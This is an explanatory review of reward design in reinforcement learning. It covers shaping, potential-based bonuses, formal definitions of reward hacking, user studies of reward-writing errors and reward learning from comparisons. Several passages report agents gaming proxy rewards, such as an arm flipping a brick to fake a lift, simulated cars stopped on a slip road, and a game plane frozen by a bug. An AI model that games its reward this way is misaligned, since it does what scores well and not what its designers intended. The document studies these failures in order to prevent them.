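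The common solution is reward shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress. Alongside the reward of 1 for a finished stack, Popov and colleagues gave 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick and 0.25 for lifting it. With only the lifting reward added, the arm slowly learned to lift. When they also rewarded it for having its fingers around the brick, it learned to lift much sooner. It learned to stack only when they also added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the lifted brick approached the second.

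The designers ran into several surprises before reaching this version. Once, the arm picked up the brick with a grip that didn't work for stacking. Another time, it did not stack the brick because letting go would have ended the reward for holding it before the reward for stacking began. The designers had added the holding reward only as a hint, but the arm treated it as a goal because both rewards were numbers in the same sum, with nothing to mark one as a hint.

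The classic example of a bad hint comes from a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm on teaching a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded the bicycle for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes the report in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell.

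Klassen gives an example with four positions in a line leading to a goal. The final move, into the goal, earns 100 points, and every other move loses 1. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. Going straight to the goal now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Moving one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. Without discounting, 107 repetitions earn more than going straight to the goal, and the total keeps growing.

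With discounting, the result depends on the discount factor:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 103 | 106 |
| Back and forth forever | 51 | 501 |

The same bonus does no harm in the first column but serious harm in the second, so a designer who tested it only at 0.99 would miss the problem.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of hint that cannot do this. The designer assigns every state a number Φ, called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from one state to the next is

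bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

In the example, suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with no discounting. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now brings an extra penalty of 3. The round trip totals (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without the hints.

The general argument is short. Adding up the discounted bonuses over a run gives

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

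Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, provided that the final state has a potential of zero if the run ends. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. The hints therefore change every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward not of this form makes a worse policy look best in some environments, though it may be harmless in others.

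The Hopper's upright bonus does not have this form, because a robot that stands still collects it on every step. If the designer instead gave upright states a potential of 1, with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would earn 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 for each step it stood still.

Safe hints also have limits. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied agents that keep a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. He proved that giving such an agent these bonuses has the same effect as adding the potentials to its initial estimates and then training it without bonuses, so badly chosen potentials can make learning slower. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, examined a measure of how much reward an agent gives up in getting from one state to another, which affects how fast it can learn, and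 proved that safe hints change this measure by at most a factor of two.

The ideal potential for a state is the highest total reward the agent could earn from there onwards. A designer who knew that would have little need to train the agent, so in practice designers use estimates. For a simple grid, Ng, Harada and Russell used the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because moves succeeded 80% of the time, and this considerably reduced learning time. It's much less clear how to estimate this for a robot halfway through a backflip. Safe hints also preserve the best policy under the original reward, even if a mistake in that reward means the policy isn't what the designer wanted.

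Popov and colleagues found another way to help the arm learn, which leaves the reward unchanged. They began each practice run at a random point along a successful attempt by a controller that could already do the task. The arm then often started close to success, so rewarding only success was enough. The arm learned the full task within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. This method requires a person or controller that can already do the task, so it would not help with a robot that nobody can operate.

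### Training as a search for mistakes

Popov and colleagues' best-known surprise was an arm that earned its reward for grasping a brick by flipping the brick over. The reward depended on the brick being at least 3 centimetres above the table, but in one version the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. Presumably that point was near one face, so flipping the brick raised the point without the arm having to hold anything.

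Lifting the brick normally would never have revealed the mistake, because a proper lift raises every point on the brick. The error affected only unusual movements, but training produces many of these and keeps the ones that score well. A reward can therefore be correct for every behaviour its author considered and still be highest for one the author didn't consider.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Switching from one policy to the other could then raise the stand-in score while lowering the true score. Otherwise, the pair is "unhackable".

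Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the stand-in reward covers only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the stand-in covers the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans or doesn't clean each room. The owner might not get a clean kitchen, but raising the stand-in reward never lowers the true reward.

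This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the kitchen with one that cleans the attic 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing:

| | Stand-in (attic and bedroom) | True reward (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Cleans the attic 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The stand-in gives the second robot a higher score, but the owner prefers the first. Something similar happens whenever a stand-in gives two policies the same score and the true reward does not. Mixing in a little of some other behaviour breaks the tie on the stand-in, and the designer can't control which policy then scores higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a stand-in is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.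 This remains true if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the stand-in, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. If there are finitely many policies to choose from, some useful unhackable stand-in always exists, but a designer may not think of it.

Skalse and colleagues note that an agent will not necessarily hack a hackable reward. Their definition counts every reversal equally, including cases where a policy is excellent by the true reward and poor by the stand-in. These cases are mostly harmless because training on the stand-in is unlikely to find such policies. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't happen to solve climate change. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against hacking for nearly all stand-ins, but it doesn't show how often hacking occurs.

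In four of the five cases where Pan and colleagues found that a stand-in reward led to a drop in the true reward, the drop came suddenly as the agents became more capable. The policies that stopped cars on the slip road had large neural networks. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed everyone else. In the epidemic simulation, the stand-in covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before visible signs of infection, which was good for health and the economy but likely to be unpopular.

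Making agents more capable in other ways had similar results. In the video game, longer training at first raised both the stand-in score and the true score, then lowered the true score. In traffic, more precise control over acceleration left the stand-in score about the same and reduced the true score. The sudden changes are the most worrying for a designer, since tests on a weaker agent would have given little warning of them.

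More capable agents sometimes did better. In the video game, one stand-in reward favoured keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

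In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, the stand-in and the true reward were strongly correlated, and agents exploited the difference anyway. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) builds on this observation to give a less strict definition of hackability. It starts from a reference policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, and requires the stand-in to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. The stand-in is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. This seems closer to what people mean by reward hacking. In the cleaning example, a robot that maximises the stand-in for attic and bedroom earns at least 2 true points, so it counts as a failure only if the reference policy already earned more than that.

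The looser definition also makes guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a written reward and proves that, under the conditions of its main theorem, the corrected reward is not hackable in Laidlaw's sense. This guarantees only that the trained agent will do no worse than the reference policy, which is far weaker than guaranteeing the behaviour the designer wanted. It may still be more useful, because a designer could hope to achieve it without already knowing the true reward.

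### Why the benchmark rewards are so short

The rewards for the standard robot tasks are short formulas with at most squared terms. If such formulas are enough for hopping, walking and running, perhaps writing rewards isn't so hard after all.

One reply is that these tasks became benchmarks partly because somebody could write a reward for them. Researchers need an agreed score to compare learning algorithms, so they tend to choose tasks that have one. The benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to write a reward for tasks in general.

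A short formula can also be hard to find. Roy's reward has four terms, and its form is easy to write down. Three numbers were missing, and no combination worked in 343 attempts. Roy adds that even if every task can in principle be expressed as a reward to maximise, that reward may not be simple.

The right formula is also hard to recognise. High average speed looks like a good measure of uncongested traffic. Popov and colleagues' list of rewards describes a brick 3 centimetres above the table as something that "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That is true only if the program measures the brick's height from the right point. The formulas for the right and wrong points are equally short and look almost identical, and the difference became clear only when a robot flipped the brick instead of holding it.

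## Testing a written reward, and how often experts get it wrong

Popov and colleagues discovered their misplaced measuring point by training an arm and watching it flip a brick. Most designers work in roughly this way. They write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does, then adjust the reward and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, learned from the researchers behind eight papers on self-driving cars how they had designed their rewards, and for all eight papers it was by trial and error.

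Trial and error can work, as when Kang and colleagues found a good definition of spin by training a robot on three candidates. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when watching the agent teaches the designer something about the goal itself, or when the designer adjusts hints without changing the goal. They object to changing the definition of the task until one algorithm does well on it, because nobody knows how the reward will work with a different algorithm or after longer training.

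### Food, water and four numbers

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a very small task. An agent moves around a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is for the agent to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

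Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. In that order, the rewards that match the aim exactly are [0, 0, 1, 1], which give one point for every step without hunger. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97% of the participants added hints to it.

The participants came from four American research universities, and more than half were PhD students. Some were experts only in a loose sense, since seven were advanced undergraduates and a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. They had an hour and tried an average of about four different rewards.

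To judge the final rewards, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each one, so the result didn't depend on how well an algorithm had learned. They then compared how long the agent stayed fed under that policy and under the best policy for the real aim. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, did not encode the task, even though each reward had only four numbers to set and the participants knew exactly how success would be measured.

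### Why drinking forever scored best

One participant, P25, reasoned aloud that having neither hunger nor thirst is best, so it should get the maximum reward of 1, and that having both is worst, so it should get −1. P25 thought being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, and gave them 0.3 and −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

To see why, suppose that food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids, and that the agent has just drunk. On a lucky trip, thirst doesn't return until the agent has reached the food. Without discounting, P25's reward gives:

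| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 on average | 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1.0) = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

Standing at the water and drinking for 29 steps earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. If thirst can return even while the agent is drinking, this falls to about 4.9, which is still more. The agent also has only a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of staying free of thirst for nine steps. On the other 61% of trips, it has to turn back unfed and ends up with a negative total.

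Removing the 0.3 for being merely hungry would not be enough, because the lucky trip would then earn 8.65 − 9 = −0.35, which is less than the 0 earned by standing still. The penalty for the thirsty walk home is also too large. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem in their own reward during the session.

P25's numbers are reasonable ratings of how good each state is, but using ratings as the reward was a mistake because the agent would add them up over 200 steps. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants rated states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. They consider this mistake the main cause of the invalid rewards.

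Knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. P23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would rather collect it at the water than look for food. Yet P23's reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state. With food and water three steps apart, the agent earns 11.35 in 17 steps on a lucky trip and 8.5 by staying at the water, so it goes to eat. With them nine steps apart, it earns 14.05 in 29 steps on a lucky trip and 14.5 by staying, so it stays. The same reward is therefore correct in one layout and wrong in the other, and a designer who tested only the first would see nothing wrong.

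### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward does well with the designer's algorithm and settings but worse than some alternative across the wider range that people might use. They trained agents with a simple algorithm on 5,196 rewards, each a set of four numbers, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept agents fed for about seven times as many steps at 0.8 as at 0.99.

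Some of this isn't really overfitting. The discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the diving Hopper, and the researchers had removed only the obviously wrong sets of numbers. A second comparison avoids both problems by varying the learning algorithm and using 107 rewards that the participants had written, all of which worked in the easy layouts. Across four algorithms, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the agent stayed fed for about 28 of every 200 steps under one algorithm and about 3 under another.

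Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in the participants' own choices by examining the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had abandoned did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, the reward that participant P20 abandoned kept the agent fed for about 28 steps in 200, while P20's final choice kept it fed for 0.2.

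The 68% probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because an abandoned reward counted as better if it gained four fed steps in 200 with any of three algorithms. The 53% is more reliable because it involves no training. Both figures come from one toy task, and Booth and colleagues note that their method needs a task whose true measure of success is already known.

They advise defining one reward to state the task and a second as a setting of the learning algorithm, which a designer may tune freely. Researchers could then compare algorithms on the first reward without favouring whichever algorithm the second one suits.

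### People with no training in AI

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that non-experts had some success at writing rewards, at least on simple tasks. Fifteen people recruited online watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they tried to specify the behaviour both as a goal and as a reward. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table of points for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

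The researchers expected goals to be easier, but 82% of the goals were wrong, compared with 53% of the rewards. In their goals, people often listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down at the end, so no final state could satisfy the whole list. This mistake did less harm in reward tables, which can include intermediate steps without contradiction.

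Two follow-ups removed most of the difference:

| Study | People | Wrong goals | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 82% | 53% |
| Videos also showed when a fact became false | 5 | 27% | 33% |
| One task, with points for facts alone | 15 | 33% | 33% |

Each percentage in the follow-ups is based on only 15 answers, so 27% and 33% differ by a single answer. A separate group of 15 people saw a finished goal or reward and picked which of three videos it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. But writing rewards took people about 1.8 times as long as writing goals, they rated it as more demanding, and 87% found goals easier.

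The share of wrong rewards, 53%, happens to match the figure for the experts, but the two tasks were very different. Rani and colleagues showed people the exact behaviour to reproduce, in settings without chance events where the robot could not get stuck in a loop. P25's reward failed because the agent could collect a small reward over and over, so Rani and colleagues' tasks lacked the main problem that led the experts to write wrong rewards. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't expect them to carry over automatically to larger tasks. The study is good evidence that ordinary people can understand the idea of scoring behaviour with points, but it provides little evidence about whether they could write a reward for a backflip.

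### Checks before training

A designer can find many of these mistakes with pencil and paper. Knox and colleagues put together eight checks and applied them to 19 published papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail. A reward that fails any of the first five checks is flawed, while failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
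|---|---|---|
| Unsafe hints | Points for how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | At least 13 of 19 gave such hints |
| Order of preference | A higher total for behaviour that everyone agrees is worse | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerance of risk | Accepts more danger than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | A trained agent has a bad habit that earns points | No disastrous cases |
| Missing considerations | Something people care about has no effect on the total | 10 of 10 |
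| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward to help the agent score well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | No mention of, say, the discount factor or the rule for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

Only the loophole check needs a trained agent. To test whether rewards rank outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Any sensible person would choose the parked car, but of the nine rewards for which they could calculate totals, seven gave the car that crashed a higher total.

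The check on risk adds a third outcome, a completed trip. Suppose a reward gives 10 points for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. Five completed trips and one crash then add up to 0, the same as staying parked. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, that is one crash every 55 kilometres, and a car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving than by staying parked. A designer who sees that figure will probably want a larger penalty.

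Knox and colleagues did this sum for the nine rewards and compared the answers with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old manages. Even the strictest would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard.)

Small crash penalties have a practical justification, because an agent that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and a large enough penalty may teach it to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive. Both remedies keep the definition of good driving separate from the help the agent needs to learn it. A low penalty was also less reckless in these papers because they were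 research, and nobody was about to put the trained car on a road. But a reward that is supposed to define good driving should at least rank a parked car above a crashed one.

Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations. A designer who uses discounting should include it, because the same reward can pass the test at one discount factor and fail it at another, as with the Hopper's dive.

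Trial and error may also hide some flaws. Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes and suspect that the designers had already noticed and removed them. Subtler mistakes remained. For example, one paper rewarded a car for keeping to the centre of the track, which stopped it from taking the best line.

A designer can also try to avoid missing and duplicate terms from the start. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes starting with a description in ordinary language and turning it into a list of basic objectives, each with a measurable quantity. The designer then selects the reward terms by a formal procedure and fits the weights last.

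### Scoring a reward against a person's rankings

The parked and crashed cars are a single comparison with an obvious answer. With many comparisons, a designer can measure how closely a reward agrees with a person. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which of two clips is better, for a number of pairs, and the designer adds up the reward for each clip to see which one gets the higher total. If there are no ties,

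score = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ (all pairs)

If the reward and the person agree on 8 pairs and disagree on 2, the score is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Full agreement gives 1, full disagreement gives −1, and a reward that picks at random would average about 0. A score of 0.6 therefore means the reward gets one pair in five wrong.

The full formula allows for ties:

score = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

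P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. If the reward ties one of the two pairs it had ranked wrongly, the score rises to 7 ÷ √(10 × 9), or about 0.74.

The score requires neither training nor a correct reward to compare against, so it is quick to recalculate after every change. Doubling every reward doesn't change the score. Adding safe hints of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described doesn't either, as long as the clips in each pair begin the same way.

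If the clips all show similar behaviour, the score can't reveal a mistake that affects only other kinds of behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set and made theirs by partly training agents on several rewards. In the food-and-water task, scores from 12 such clips closely matched scores from 1,200. A robot with many joints can move in far more ways than an agent on a 4 × 4 grid, so testing its reward would presumably take more clips.

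The score also counts every disagreement equally, so ranking a crash above a parked car lowers it no more than reversing two nearly identical trips. A designer should look at which pairs cause the disagreements as well as at the total.

In a first test, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. Many of the rewards rated states as in P25, so they were hard to judge by eye. However, the "expert" preferences behind the scores came from the task's own measure of success, which made them more consistent than a real person's would be.

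### Tuning a lunar lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of choosing the weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. The reward has eight terms, such as distance from the pad, tilt, fuel use and crashing. One of the researchers had judged pairs of clips by eye, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs.

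Everyone could see the total that their current weights gave each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the alignment score. The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards and measured how often the lander touched the pad. The average was 63% for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The group with the score also found the work about 30% less demanding.

The averages conceal how uneven the results were:

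| Group | Alignment score of final reward | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0.24 | 0% |
| Without the score | 0.41 | 0% |
| Without the score | 0.61 | 0% |
| Without the score | 0.64 | 99% |
| Without the score | 0.68 | 0% |
| With the score | 0.42 | 0% |
| With the score | 0.62 | 100% |
| With the score | 0.73 | 17% |
| With the score | 0.75 | 60% |
| With the score | 0.76 | 100% |
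| With the score | 0.81 | 99% |

The 20% is one success among five people. The difference between the groups just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), and one more success in the smaller group would have weakened the result considerably.

Every reward that scored below 0.6 failed completely. Two of them mistakenly gave points for moving away from the pad, and another gave 20 points for crashing. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the score hardly predicted the outcome. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This ranks clips sensibly but doesn't help an agent that has never landed, which is probably why the agent reached the pad only 17% of the time. The score measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, not how easily an agent can learn from it.

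Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. One person needed only 5 changes to reach 100%, while another made 89. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand was too laborious, and then had a program choose the weights from the same kind of comparisons.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these tests try to find mistakes before an agent acts on them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that some mistakes will remain and changes how the agent uses the reward. An agent normally treats the written reward as the definition of its goal. In this method, the agent treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted, taking into account the environment the designer wrote it for.

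Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so the designer never thinks about lava. The robot is later used on a map that has lava. Read literally, the reward doesn't penalize lava, so the robot drives straight through it.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

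chance of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for how good the designer is at the job. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which goals could have led the designer to write that reward. The training map had no lava, so goals that penalise lava, ignore it or reward it would all have produced the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore gives no evidence for choosing between them, and the robot remains uncertain about lava but fairly sure about grass.

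It still has to decide what to do. Say each step costs 1 point and the robot considers three possible values for a square of lava:

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, crossing one lava square | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| 8 steps, avoiding lava | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that plans using the average of the possible rewards takes the short route through the lava, just as it would if the reward were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case, which makes it take the longer route around the lava.

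In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it observed each square as 50 raw numbers, none of them labelled as lava. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about a new kind of square. Because the written reward might rely on either sensor, the robot went to a target that both identified.

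A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer in such cases. Their method also assumes that the true goal is a weighted sum of the available measurements. It has to solve many planning problems, which limited it to small maps. The researchers generated the flawed rewards themselves, so no human designer took part.

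The food-and-water study supplies some of that missing human evidence, and it is mixed. The method assumes that a written reward produces roughly the right behaviour in the setting the designer had in mind. P23's reward fits this assumption well, because it worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart. An agent that knew which layout P23 had in mind would have reason to distrust the reward in the other. P25's reward is harder for the method to handle, because a designer who rates states and forgets that rewards add up can get even the intended setting wrong. Booth and colleagues propose building such habitual errors into the method, so that the agent could correct for them when it works out what the designer meant.

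## Asking people for comparisons and fitting a reward to them

To learn a reward, Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two clips was better, mainly because they had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They noticed this most on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip.

They published no measurements of this, but it is plausible. Someone scoring clips out of 10 while the Hopper learns to flip might give an 8 to the first attempt that gets halfway round, because everything before it was worse, and give the same clip a 3 an hour later. In a comparison, the person judges both clips at the same time, so a change in their standard does less harm.

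Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give another reason. People who can't steer a very non-human body also find it hard to say whether a single action was good. They can more easily judge how a stretch of behaviour turned out.

### Exact scores, single frames and the length of a clip

Comparisons may work better than scores even when the scores are perfect. Christiano and colleagues tested this with their simulated evaluator, which knew the true reward. In one version it chose between two clips, and in the other it reported each clip's exact total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains far more information than a choice. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

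They think the varying size of the robot rewards explains the difference. They fitted the scores by minimising the squared error, which large totals dominate. If a clip's true total is 500, a prediction that is 10% off has a squared error of 2,500. If another clip's total is 5, a prediction of 0 has a squared error of only 25. The fitting therefore mainly reduces errors on the large totals and may miss the differences between poor clips, which matter most to an agent that has just started to learn. With comparisons, the predictions only have to put the clips in the right order.

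On the robot tasks, they also tried having people compare single frames instead of clips. The results were much worse, and they concluded that matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. This may be because a single frame doesn't show the movement before and after it. For example, a frame of the Hopper upside down in mid-air could come from a perfect backflip or from a fall.

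Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to compare them. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that range, which were one to two seconds long.

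### One bit per answer

A plain choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the program had given one clip an 88% chance of being chosen, the answer carries about half a bit on average. If it had given one clip a 100% chance, the answer carries no information.

The backflip took about 900 comparisons. If all of them were plain choices, they carried at most 900 bits, enough to store about 112 characters of text. So little information can be enough because the answers only have to select among the rewards that the network could easily learn, rather than describe a backflip. The clips already contain the movements, and the network tends to give similar rewards to similar moments.

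A rating can carry more information than a comparison, since a score on a ten-point scale carries up to 3.3 bits, and the person watches one clip instead of two. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, make this argument for ratings and add that a comparison doesn't show whether either clip is any good. For example, someone who sees two terrible flips can call them equal but can't report that both are terrible.

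Their method uses only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each rating class and ranks the clips by the total reward it predicts for them. The penalty is the average squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67. This avoids the trouble with large totals, because a clip's rank doesn't depend on how far its total is ahead of the others.

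Kharyal and colleagues tested their rating method on six simulated robot tasks against an older rating method and three methods that use comparisons. A program supplied the feedback. Their method learned significantly faster than all the others on three tasks and reached a higher final score on four tasks. Each method received the same number of answers, so a person would have had to watch twice as many clips for the comparison methods. But the methods also differed in how they chose clips and when they asked about them, so the improvement may not be entirely due to ratings.

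They then collected ratings from eight people. Participants chose their own scales of 4 to 12 classes and reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The new method again beat the older rating method. Participants made no comparisons, so the study can't show whether ratings or comparisons suit people better. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work by White and colleagues, who found that rating took people less effort than comparing.

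Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published findings favour comparisons over ratings, and that they know of only one that favours ratings. One weakness of ratings is that the best items all get the top score. Once a robot flips well, every clip might earn a 10, but a comparison can still separate a good flip from a slightly better one.

They propose asking for both. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality, whose score the program learns along with the others. In simulations with a fixed budget, a mixture of ratings and comparisons beat either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the program directed its comparisons at those items. This makes sense because quick ratings can find the good items and comparisons can then rank them. The data were artificial, and the work is about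 scoring items such as videos and texts, so the result is only weak evidence about robots.

### Demonstrations and descriptions

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares these kinds of feedback mathematically, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A demonstration shows that one behaviour is at least as good as every other from the same starting point, while comparisons can also rank behaviours that start in different places. The paper proves that comparisons therefore leave less doubt about the reward than demonstrations do, and less than corrections, in which a person improves on what the robot did.

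This result concerns what someone could learn from every possible comparison, so it doesn't mean that one comparison tells you more than one demonstration. A perfect demonstration is implicitly ranked above every worse attempt from the same start, while a comparison ranks one clip above only one other. Demonstrations are still the better choice when somebody can provide them easily.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including the Hopper. They trained rewards on 10,000 examples of ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, or comparisons between descriptions. Several kinds worked well, and the two based on descriptions were generally best, though demonstrations worked best on a swimming robot.

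A "description" in this experiment was a group of similar moments with their average true reward, which comes close to giving the program the reward function itself. Someone who can recognise a backflip but not define one couldn't supply those averages, so the result has little bearing on such tasks.

### From an answer to a number

To fit a reward to comparisons, the program adds up the predicted reward over each of the two clips and turns the difference between the sums into a probability that a person would prefer one clip to the other. It then adjusts the network to make the answers people gave more probable.

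Christiano and colleagues used a plain sum without discounting, which assumes that people don't care when in the clip something happens. For the second step they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring items from paired comparisons. It gives each clip a strength and makes its chance of being chosen equal to its share of the combined strength. Strengths have to be positive and sums of rewards may be negative, so the strength of a clip with sum A is exp(A):

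chance of choosing the first clip = exp(A) ÷ (exp(A) + exp(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(A) gives

chance of choosing the first clip = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(A − B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give 50%, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The Elo system for chess similarly converts a difference in rating into a chance of winning.

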